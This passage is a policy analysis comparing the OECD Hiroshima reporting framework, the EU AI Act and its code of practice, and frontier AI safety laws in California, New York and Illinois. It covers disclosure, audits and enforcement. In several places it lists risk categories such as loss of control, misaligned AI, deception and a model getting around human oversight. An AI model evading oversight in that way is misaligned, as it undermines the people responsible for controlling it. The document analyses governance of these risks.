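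| It signed an information-sharing agreement as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Whether the Forum confirms the membership and the agreement | What Anthropic shared, and when |
| It uses incident reports to help identify risks (answered "yes") | Almost nothing | Which reports it used and what it changed |
| All staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join | Almost nothing, without access to staff or records | Whether the training takes place and what staff learn |

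Anthropic's answer about staff training is one of the more specific in the report. The company said that staff receive security and privacy training when they are hired and every year afterward. An auditor could quickly check this against a list of employees and the training records, but the public has to rely on the company's statement. The detail is still useful because a former employee would know if it was false.

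Most of Anthropic's other answers refer readers to the hub, including its answer to the first question, on how it classifies risks. Anthropic last updated its summary page on 23 July 2026, so readers today may find text that did not exist when the company filed the report. The wording can also be loose. In one copy of the hub, Anthropic lists techniques that it "may employ", including threat modelling and red teaming, but that sentence alone does not commit it to using any of them on a particular model.

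Hitachi's November 2025 report answers the same opening question differently, by describing the company's own ethical principles and its standards of conduct for planning an AI project, putting the AI into use, and maintaining it. The answer is general, and an outsider would struggle to check whether project teams follow it. But the text is fixed and dated, so a reader can compare it with Hitachi's second report and see what changed.

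The OECD's tick boxes should reduce the number of answers that consist only of a link. They will not make it much easier to check claims like the one about staff training, because the evidence is inside the company.

### What the second round adds on AI agents

Version 2.0 has already produced counts of how many organisations report a given practice, which the first round could not. The first findings come from two posts by OECD staff, who note that the views are their own and not the OECD's. *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, introduces the 31 reports that organisations filed between June and September. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, covers AI agents.

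Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have only a handful for internal research, while at least one has put agent features into thousands of product releases. The agents' uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's whole life. Only eight describe assessing the entire system around the agent, including the tools it can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports.

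The last figure is probably the most important of the three. A model that can only summarise documents is a minor risk, but the same model is a serious one if it can also make payments or delete files, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. Company size doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since one company with fewer than ten employees reports checking what each of its AI tools can connect to and what the tool could do without a person acting.

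The six organisations that reported no specific practices for agents may have none, or may have left them out of their answers. Each organisation also counts once, so a tiny consultancy has the same weight as a company whose agents serve millions of people. The figure of 20 out of 26 therefore does not measure what share of the agents in use have gone through a risk assessment. It also cannot be used to judge whether companies have improved since 2025, because the first questionnaire did not mention agents and many of the organisations that answered it were different.

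Even so, this information is better than what the first round provided. A company that deploys agents but assesses only the underlying model can now see that eight others report assessing more than that, and can read their reports to learn how.

### Which risk does each measure address?

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that version 2.0 still leaves out the most basic information. The OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to, or which measures address each risk. The paper argues that a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming a single risk.

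They credit the new questionnaire for its structure, its separate roles and its questions about agents and severe risks. They also acknowledge that some of its tick boxes refer to particular areas of risk, and that it invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But this description is optional, as the OECD's text lists it among several things that organisations "may also describe" after explaining how they set thresholds.

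Saeri and colleagues studied what 200 of the world's largest listed companies disclose about AI when nobody asks them about particular risks. They took the top 100 by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. For each company they collected the annual report and any other public documents that discussed AI risks or governance, 539 documents in all. They used a language model to sort the relevant passages by 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to loss of human control over decisions, and people reviewed the results. They counted a risk as reported if the company recognised that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response.

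Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Companies mentioned familiar problems most often. Among the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks. Only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as deception or a system's ability to spread itself. None acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems, although a separate panel of 272 experts had rated this among the most severe risks. Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Of these, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it.

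Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported some step to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to connect it with a particular risk. Only 68 companies acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a step without acknowledging any of them.

This study did not measure the quality of Hiroshima reports. Many of the companies in the sample, such as the oil producer Saudi Aramco, have never filed one, and OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The documents date from early 2026 or earlier, before version 2.0 existed. A company may also manage a risk well without discussing it publicly. Still, the figures raise doubts that companies will connect risks and measures voluntarily, a step that version 2.0 leaves optional.

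Whether reports need complete lists of risks depends on what the reports are for. OECD staff list peer learning among the framework's aims, along with building trust and promoting consistency between countries. A company could learn enough from a good description of how a rival limits an agent's access to other systems to copy the approach, even if the rival's list of risks were incomplete. Demanding full lists might also make reports worse if lawyers responded by cataloguing every imaginable danger. Bogen and colleagues similarly warn that asking for too much detail could discourage participation, particularly among smaller companies.

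The objection is stronger when the aim of reporting is to build trust. An investor or regulator wants to know whether a company has overlooked something, and a list of good practices doesn't show that. If a bank reports six security measures and never mentions fraud, a reader can't tell whether the bank considers fraud unlikely, deals with it elsewhere or hasn't thought about it.

There is little evidence so far of how much companies learn from one another's reports. Bogen and colleagues say that organisations see the framework as a way to find out how others manage risks, but do not identify a company that changed a practice after reading another's report. Linking each measure to the problem it was meant to solve would also help companies learn from one another, because a company needs to know a measure's purpose before copying it. Restricting internet access during testing, for example,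 might protect a company's confidential data or stop an agent from attacking outside systems. These purposes call for different restrictions, but the tick box for limits on internet access is the same for both.

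## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

A company can complete a Hiroshima report without linking its safeguards to particular risks. Under the EU's rules for the most capable models, it has to identify the risks first, analyse each one and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The binding AI Act imposes this duty, but most of the detail is in the voluntary EU code of practice.

### From two articles to a set of documents

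Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) criticises this measure because a smaller model can acquire many of a larger one's abilities by learning from it, while staying below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other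 grounds, but only if it is aware of the model.

Articles 53 and 55 do not explain in much detail how to assess a risk. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

| Document | Legal basis | Who receives it | Publication |
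|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Article 53 | AI Office and companies building on the model, on request | Encouraged |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 | No routine recipient | Summary encouraged |
| Summary of training content | Article 53 | The public | Required |
| Safety and security framework | Article 55 | AI Office, without redactions | Summary, if needed to limit risk |
| Model report | Article 55 | AI Office, before release | Summary, if needed to limit risk |

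Signatories document their models on a standard form that covers architecture and size, intended uses, the training method, the origin and volume of the data, and the computing power and energy used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories keep this record for at least ten years and normally take no more than 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. The summary of training content is separate from the code and follows a Commission template.

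The safety and security framework describes how a company handles systemic risks in general. It has to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also assigns responsibilities and explains how advice from governments and other outside parties affects release decisions. Signatories reassess the framework at least once a year and send each new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

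The model report applies these procedures to one model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes model reports as "basically system cards" that go to the AI Office. A company has more freedom, though, over what it puts in a system card. The code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter has to manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

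Of these documents, the framework is most like a Hiroshima report, because both describe company-wide procedures. No part of a Hiroshima report corresponds closely to the model report.

### What a signature is worth in law

Until European technical standards are available, Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

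Slaughter and May point out that, under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company could carry out every measure and still have to defend itself after a serious failure. The firm also thinks the code goes further than the Act in many areas, so signatories may take on extra work without knowing how much protection they will get. The firm expects the code to become a framework for discussions with regulators, in which signatories have some goodwill and a few ready-made defences.

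Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting one. When the first companies signed, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

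A provider that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the code. The Commission also warns that it may ask these providers for information and model access more often, because it will know less about how they comply. Even a company that rejects the code may therefore have to compare its measures with it, whereas a company that ignores the Hiroshima code does not have to explain itself to anyone.

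Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also sign only some chapters, but then lose the benefits for the chapters they leave out.

### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By April 2026 its list had 28 names. A later version, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. Eight organisations no longer appear, and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The Commission gives no reasons for the changes, but none of the eight was a leading model developer.

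The remaining signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, calling it too restrictive. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears on the latest list.

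OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have signed the EU code and report under the Hiroshima framework, but Mistral AI and xAI have signed all or part of the code without filing a Hiroshima report.

Most Hiroshima participants have no reason to sign the EU code. Only five of the 56 organisations on the OECD's May 2026 pledge list have signed it: Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others build products on other companies' models or only use those models, so Articles 53 and 55 may not apply to them.

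### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches and impose fines a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

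Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the AI Office cannot yet hold every model to the full rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

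According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there were recently, how they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The OECD has no power to make companies answer such questions.

The AI Office has also given outsiders ways to supply evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on. A customer who finds that a supplier's documentation is wrong can therefore report it, but a reader of a Hiroshima report has no such channel.

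It is unclear whether the EU AI Office has enough staff. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

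In November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups also warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, called for the EU to develop its own ability to check claims about computing power and test results. The threat of a fine gives a company a strong reason to be truthful in its model report, but it doesn't mean anyone has repeated its tests.

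### What Article 56 says about international approaches

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The Hiroshima process was an obvious approach to consider. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the European think tank interface, lists it with the Seoul safety commitments among the initiatives that preceded the EU code.

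The instruction concerns how the AI Office helps to prepare a code. It does not entitle a company to submit a Hiroshima report instead of an EU document, or require the AI Office to copy the G7's wording. The code itself refers to international work more specifically. When signatories look for systemic risks, they must consider guidance from an international network of government AI safety institutes, if it has official endorsement.

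Article 56 could matter more when the code changes. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, which means by July 2027. The office could then use the OECD's wording for questions that appear in both schemes, such as who has authority to approve a release. Companies could use the same paragraph in both, and the legal duties would stay the same.

### One risk assessment in both regimes

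Suppose a developer is about to release the model from the earlier example, which may be able to find and exploit software flaws without human help. If the developer has signed the EU code, its assessment has roughly five steps:

1. It describes scenarios in which this ability could cause large-scale harm, such as criminals using the model to shut down hospital networks.
2. It tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and expert opinion.
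3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.
4. It compares the result with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities or users get around the safeguards.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then assesses the risk again.

The developer records this work in the model report and has to repeat the assessment if the assumptions behind its decision stop being true, for instance because the model gains access to new tools.

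The Hiroshima questions on thresholds, testing methods and release decisions cover the same activity. The OECD also asks whether any national AI safety institutes are involved. The developer can answer all these questions without mentioning the hospital scenario, the estimated likelihood of harm or the tier that the new model reached.

| | EU code and AI Act | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Scenarios, tests, risk estimates and the reasons for release, for one model | Methods, thresholds and decision process, usually for the whole organisation |
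| Recipient | AI Office | Anyone |
| Publicity | At most a summary | Full text |
| Timing | Before release, then updates | At least every 12 months |
| Possible penalty | Corrective orders and fines | Removal from the OECD's brand page |

Some of the difference in detail is deliberate, because a full public account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. As a result, a hospital that buys software built on the model may never see more than a summary of the EU report.

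The Commission and the OECD also penalize different things. The Commission can fine a provider for assessing a risk badly, even if the provider described its work honestly. The OECD can remove a company from the brand page for conduct that contradicts its report, but not for weak practices that it reports accurately. A developer that truthfully reports doing little testing before release could therefore stay on the page, but telling the AI Office the same thing might mean admitting that it had broken the law.

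### What the CeSIA mapping measures

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who has led CeSIA, and Jonathan Salter presented the results in a September OECD post, *Bridging frameworks*. They report that 80% of the OECD's questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

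Read literally, "these" means the questions that the EU regime covers, so about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58) would have strong or partial alignment. If Ségerie and Salter meant all the questions, the share would be 58%.

| Share of all Hiroshima questions | If 58% refers to covered questions | If 58% refers to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or partial alignment | 46% | 58% |
| Covered, but with weaker alignment | 34% | 22% |
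| Not covered | 20% | 20% |

The 58% may refer to the whole questionnaire rather than only the covered questions. If CeSIA counted the 31 main questions, 25 covered questions would make 81%, close to the published figure. Neither 14 nor 15 out of 25 rounds to 58%, but 18 out of 31 does. This isn't conclusive, because CeSIA may also have counted the follow-up questions, and with more than 70 questions both interpretations can fit. Reading the 58% literally, as a share of the covered questions, gives 46% of the whole questionnaire, which is the lower and more cautious figure to quote.

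Because the figure combines "strong" and "partial" alignment, a company also can't use it to estimate how much time it would save. A strong match might let the company copy a paragraph from its EU documents, while a partial one might save it only some research.

The two schemes are close on copyright. The EU code's five copyright measures cover a written policy, lawful access to websites, respect for website owners' instructions to crawlers, limits on infringing outputs, and a contact point for complaints. The OECD offers a tick box on each of these subjects. It also offers one for describing AI training as a "non-consumptive use" of data, a copyright argument with no counterpart in the EU measures.

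A ticked box is weak evidence that a company complies with the EU code. A company can tick the box for a contact point if it has published an email address, but the code also requires it to consider complaints fairly and respond in good time.

The mapping also runs in only one direction, from the OECD's questions to matching EU requirements, so it does not show how many EU requirements a Hiroshima report would satisfy. For example, if eight of a questionnaire's ten questions each match a different requirement in a law with 100 requirements, 80% of the questions have a match but only 8% of the requirements do.

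The share of EU duties that the Hiroshima questions cover is unknown, but several duties clearly have no equivalent in them. For example, the OECD does not ask companies when they expect their models to reach the next risk tier, or what risk estimate they relied on for a particular release. The EU can also require more documents. A developer that releases four models with systemic risk in a year has to document its assessment of each one for the AI Office, but it can file a single Hiroshima report.

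### Reusing evidence without implying compliance

The mapping still supports a practical argument for doing the EU work first. Ségerie and Salter say that a signatory can reuse much of the same evidence for its Hiroshima report. If a company has already decided who may approve a release and recorded this in its EU framework, it can describe the same process to the OECD. This gives the company a public account that customers outside Europe can compare with those of other companies.

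Reuse works much less well in the other direction. A company that has refused to sign the EU code could include its Hiroshima report in the evidence it gives the AI Office. But a general description of its testing would fill few of the gaps in a gap analysis, because the AI Office would still need to see what the company did for the specific model.

Even a signatory has to remove confidential details and turn findings about one model into a description of its usual practice. That description can mislead readers if the company tests its flagship model much more thoroughly than its others. Reuse also saves work mainly for model developers, because a small firm that only uses other companies' models has no safety framework or model report to draw on.

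A bigger worry is that customers will take a Hiroshima report as proof that a company complies with EU law. Some of the promotion makes this mistake more likely. Ségerie and Salter write that the questionnaire is "aligned with the EU regulatory framework", though they add that it complements EU regulation rather than replacing it. Futurium's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a post on a Commission community website, presents Hiroshima reports as a way to demonstrate accountability beyond the legal minimum. A report can do that only if the company has already met the legal minimum, and the OECD does not check whether it has.

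The questionnaire's tick box for the EU code has a similar weakness because it does not distinguish a full signatory from a company like xAI that signed one chapter, or from one that never signed but borrowed some ideas. A company could prevent this confusion by naming the chapters it has signed and the models they cover. Otherwise, a customer has to check the Commission's list, which shows that a supplier has promised to follow the code but not whether it has done so.

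## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, and each state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow it. The EU code relies less on publication, since developers send their most detailed safety documents to a regulator and may publish only summaries.

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers.

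### Who has to comply

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Californian law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes any later fine-tuning in the total. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

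Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state. They also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers. Most organisations that have pledged to file Hiroshima reports are therefore outside these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

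The number of models that qualify is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that only three models exceed the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. This is probably too low, since Anthropic also treats SB 53 as binding on it. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

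### What developers publish and what they send to the state

New York and Illinois copied most of the definitions and much of the structure of California's law. The table shows the duties of large developers. It is based on the Californian text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

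| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Sent to the state | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use of models | Same, plus registration every two years | Same, plus annual registration and the redacted audit report |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
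| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

Each state requires the framework to cover the same ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risk from a developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around human oversight.

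California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. An official in New York would therefore have a better basis for objecting to a vague answer. Illinois also requires the summaries in developers' model reports to be machine-readable, which should make them easier for researchers to compare.

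To register in New York or Illinois, developers name their contacts and major owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Registration has little to do with safety testing. A developer that operates without registering can owe $1,000 a day.

### How a voluntary practice became a duty

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. California's legislators tried to go further than this practice with a bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened a group of experts to propose a new approach. SB 53 grew out of that work.

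New York's legislature adopted, almost word for word, California's finding that developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent. Both states made it compulsory to publish a document that companies had designed for themselves, and fixed the list of topics it must cover.

Industry practice also seems to have limited what could pass. CSIS found that the more demanding state proposals failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow, according to an earlier *SB 53* analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In New York, negotiators dropped both audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE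 Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

For a company that had already published a good framework, the main change is that the framework is now binding. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts will test whether every new model can help people develop biological weapons, and then releases a model without that testing. Before 2026, it would have faced criticism. Now California's attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework. The developer can still withdraw the promise, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

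California bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. The ban is not limited to documents that the law requires, so it appears to cover Hiroshima reports. A large developer that knowingly gave the OECD a false account of its tests for biological weapons risks could face a penalty in California, though the OECD could only remove the company from its brand page.

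This protection doesn't cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It also wouldn't normally cover a false answer about discrimination or watermarking, because those subjects are not catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of turnover. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt most of these companies more than the fine.

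Penalizing companies for breaking promises can also discourage them from making ambitious ones. A cautious lawyer might replace "we will test every model" with "we test models as appropriate". Anthropic can put its more ambitious promises in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rather than in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with SB 53.

A court might not accept this separation. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, a court might have to decide whether it had also broken its legal framework. Even if it had not, falsely claiming to follow the policy could violate the ban on misleading statements.

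### Illinois adds an auditor

A penalty for breaking a framework is of little use if nobody outside the company can detect a violation. California relies partly on employees to report violations or serious dangers, and its law protects those who do. Illinois has similar protections and adds an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from documenting risk management towards showing that it works.

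The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. It can see the unredacted versions of what the developer published, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

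The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the state a redacted copy and publishes that copy with a summary. The law is unclear about whether officials can see the redacted material. It gives them access to the report "with redactions" but also exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

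An audit of this kind could settle questions that a Hiroshima report leaves open, such as whether a company carried out the tests it described. It would not necessarily show that the tests were good enough. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, which let developers set their own thresholds. A developer could therefore set a dangerously high threshold, follow its framework exactly and receive a favourable report.

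The ban on misleading statements is in the same section of the law as the audit duty. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section might therefore need to compare the company's records with its public claims, possibly including its Hiroshima report. The law does not specify how widely the auditor must search for such claims.

### How the laws treat international standards

The first of the ten framework topics is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California does not name specific standards or set a minimum number of them.

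The Hiroshima code doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Governments wrote it, so it is hardly an industry consensus, and it is a code of conduct rather than a technical standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Only listing the code would add little, especially in New York, where the description has to be detailed. A useful entry would say which part of the code changed which procedure.

International standards can also influence who has to comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, taking into account similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the 10²⁶ threshold would still require new legislation.

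### One company's legal framework and Hiroshima report

Anthropic filed its first Hiroshima report in April 2025, eight months before it published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified the company as the first major developer to detail how it would comply with SB 53.

The 2025 Hiroshima report refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for most of its answers. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy there as its framework for catastrophic risks. By July 2026, it had added the new legal framework it wrote for California to that entry and marked the entry as relevant to the Hiroshima code, making the California document part of its evidence for a voluntary commitment.

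The legal framework and the Hiroshima material on the hub overlap substantially, since both cover capability thresholds, safeguards, security and incident handling. The hub also covers privacy, intellectual property, AI-generated content and public benefits, none of which is among California's ten topics or mentioned in Anthropic's description of the legal framework.

The lists of severe risks are less consistent. The table compares them as they appear on the hub in July 2026.

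| Risk | Legal framework | Thresholds in the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Not listed |
| Sabotage by AI, loss of control or misaligned AI | Yes | Yes, in high-stakes settings |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Not listed |
| Automated research, such as AI development | Not listed | Yes |

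Someone who read only the voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no formal assessment of cyberattacks, while someone who read only the legal framework could miss the company's concern about automated AI research. The documents differ partly because the framework also serves legal requirements outside California. For example, the EU code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, so the company probably added it later for the EU.

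The hub's entry on identifying risks describes both lists, but the hub labels it as relevant only to commitments that companies made in Seoul. The entry should also have the Hiroshima code's label, because identifying risks is part of that code's first action. Anthropic could fix most of these problems with a short table showing which document covers which risk and why.

### How an equivalence clause works

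New York and Illinois have adopted versions of California's equivalence clause, which lets a developer comply by declaring that it will follow a federal document the state has designated. These clauses are the clearest legal form of equivalence between AI reporting regimes.

If a developer chooses the federal route, the designated federal rule replaces the state's own, even where the federal rule is stricter. For example, a designated federal rule might require developers to report an incident within 48 hours, while New York's own limit is 72 hours. A developer that chose the federal route and reported after 60 hours would violate New York law, even though the report would have met the state's own deadline.

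California and New York limit their clauses to incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and model reports. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. This seems sensible, because the developer writes only one report and the state doesn't lose information.

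Illinois's clause is broader because it covers the whole law, but its conditions are stricter. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's, and it must require comparable incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The law requires the state agency to designate at least one such document, but Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier developers, so the agency has nothing to designate unless other federal rules meet every condition.

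None of these clauses accepts a foreign or international scheme. Another Illinois bill shows that legislators have considered accepting one. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

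Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a similar protocol could meet the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under a separate clause, compliance with another state's similar framework would count. SB 315, the law Illinois enacted, has none of these options.

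A legislature could in principle write a similar clause for Hiroshima reporting, but companies filing a Hiroshima report only describe what they do, while those that agree to be bound by the EU code take on specific duties. The state would therefore have to add its own minimum requirements and a way to check them, so the clause would save much less work.

### A common floor or a patchwork

One argument for state laws is that there is no federal one. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 despite preferring national rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", because it expected AI to keep advancing before Washington agreed on rules. Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed California's law, so a developer can write one framework for all three states and use it everywhere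 else.

Minimum legal requirements like these also bind companies such as xAI that have stayed out of the Hiroshima framework. Other states can then add requirements, as Illinois has with audits, and federal legislators can see how well those additions work.

Critics worry about the cost of following several similar laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, and the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On the default schedule, a developer covered by all three laws would send 12 summaries of internal risks a year, four to each state. The developer could often send the same text to all three, but it would need approval from New York and Illinois to use a different schedule there, while California lets it choose any reasonable one.

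Even specialists find the laws easy to confuse. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the final text sets it at 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents anonymous internal reporting, with monthly updates to the employee, as an advance on California's SB 53, which contains the same requirement. Compliance teams therefore have to check the statutes themselves, and recheck them whenever they change.

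Fragmentation is less of a problem for public documents than for filings. The three states ask for nearly the same framework and accept existing system cards that contain the required information. But registering in New York doesn't count in Illinois, and no state accepts an incident report filed with another state in place of its own. A shared filing portal would remove much of this duplication without weakening any of the laws.

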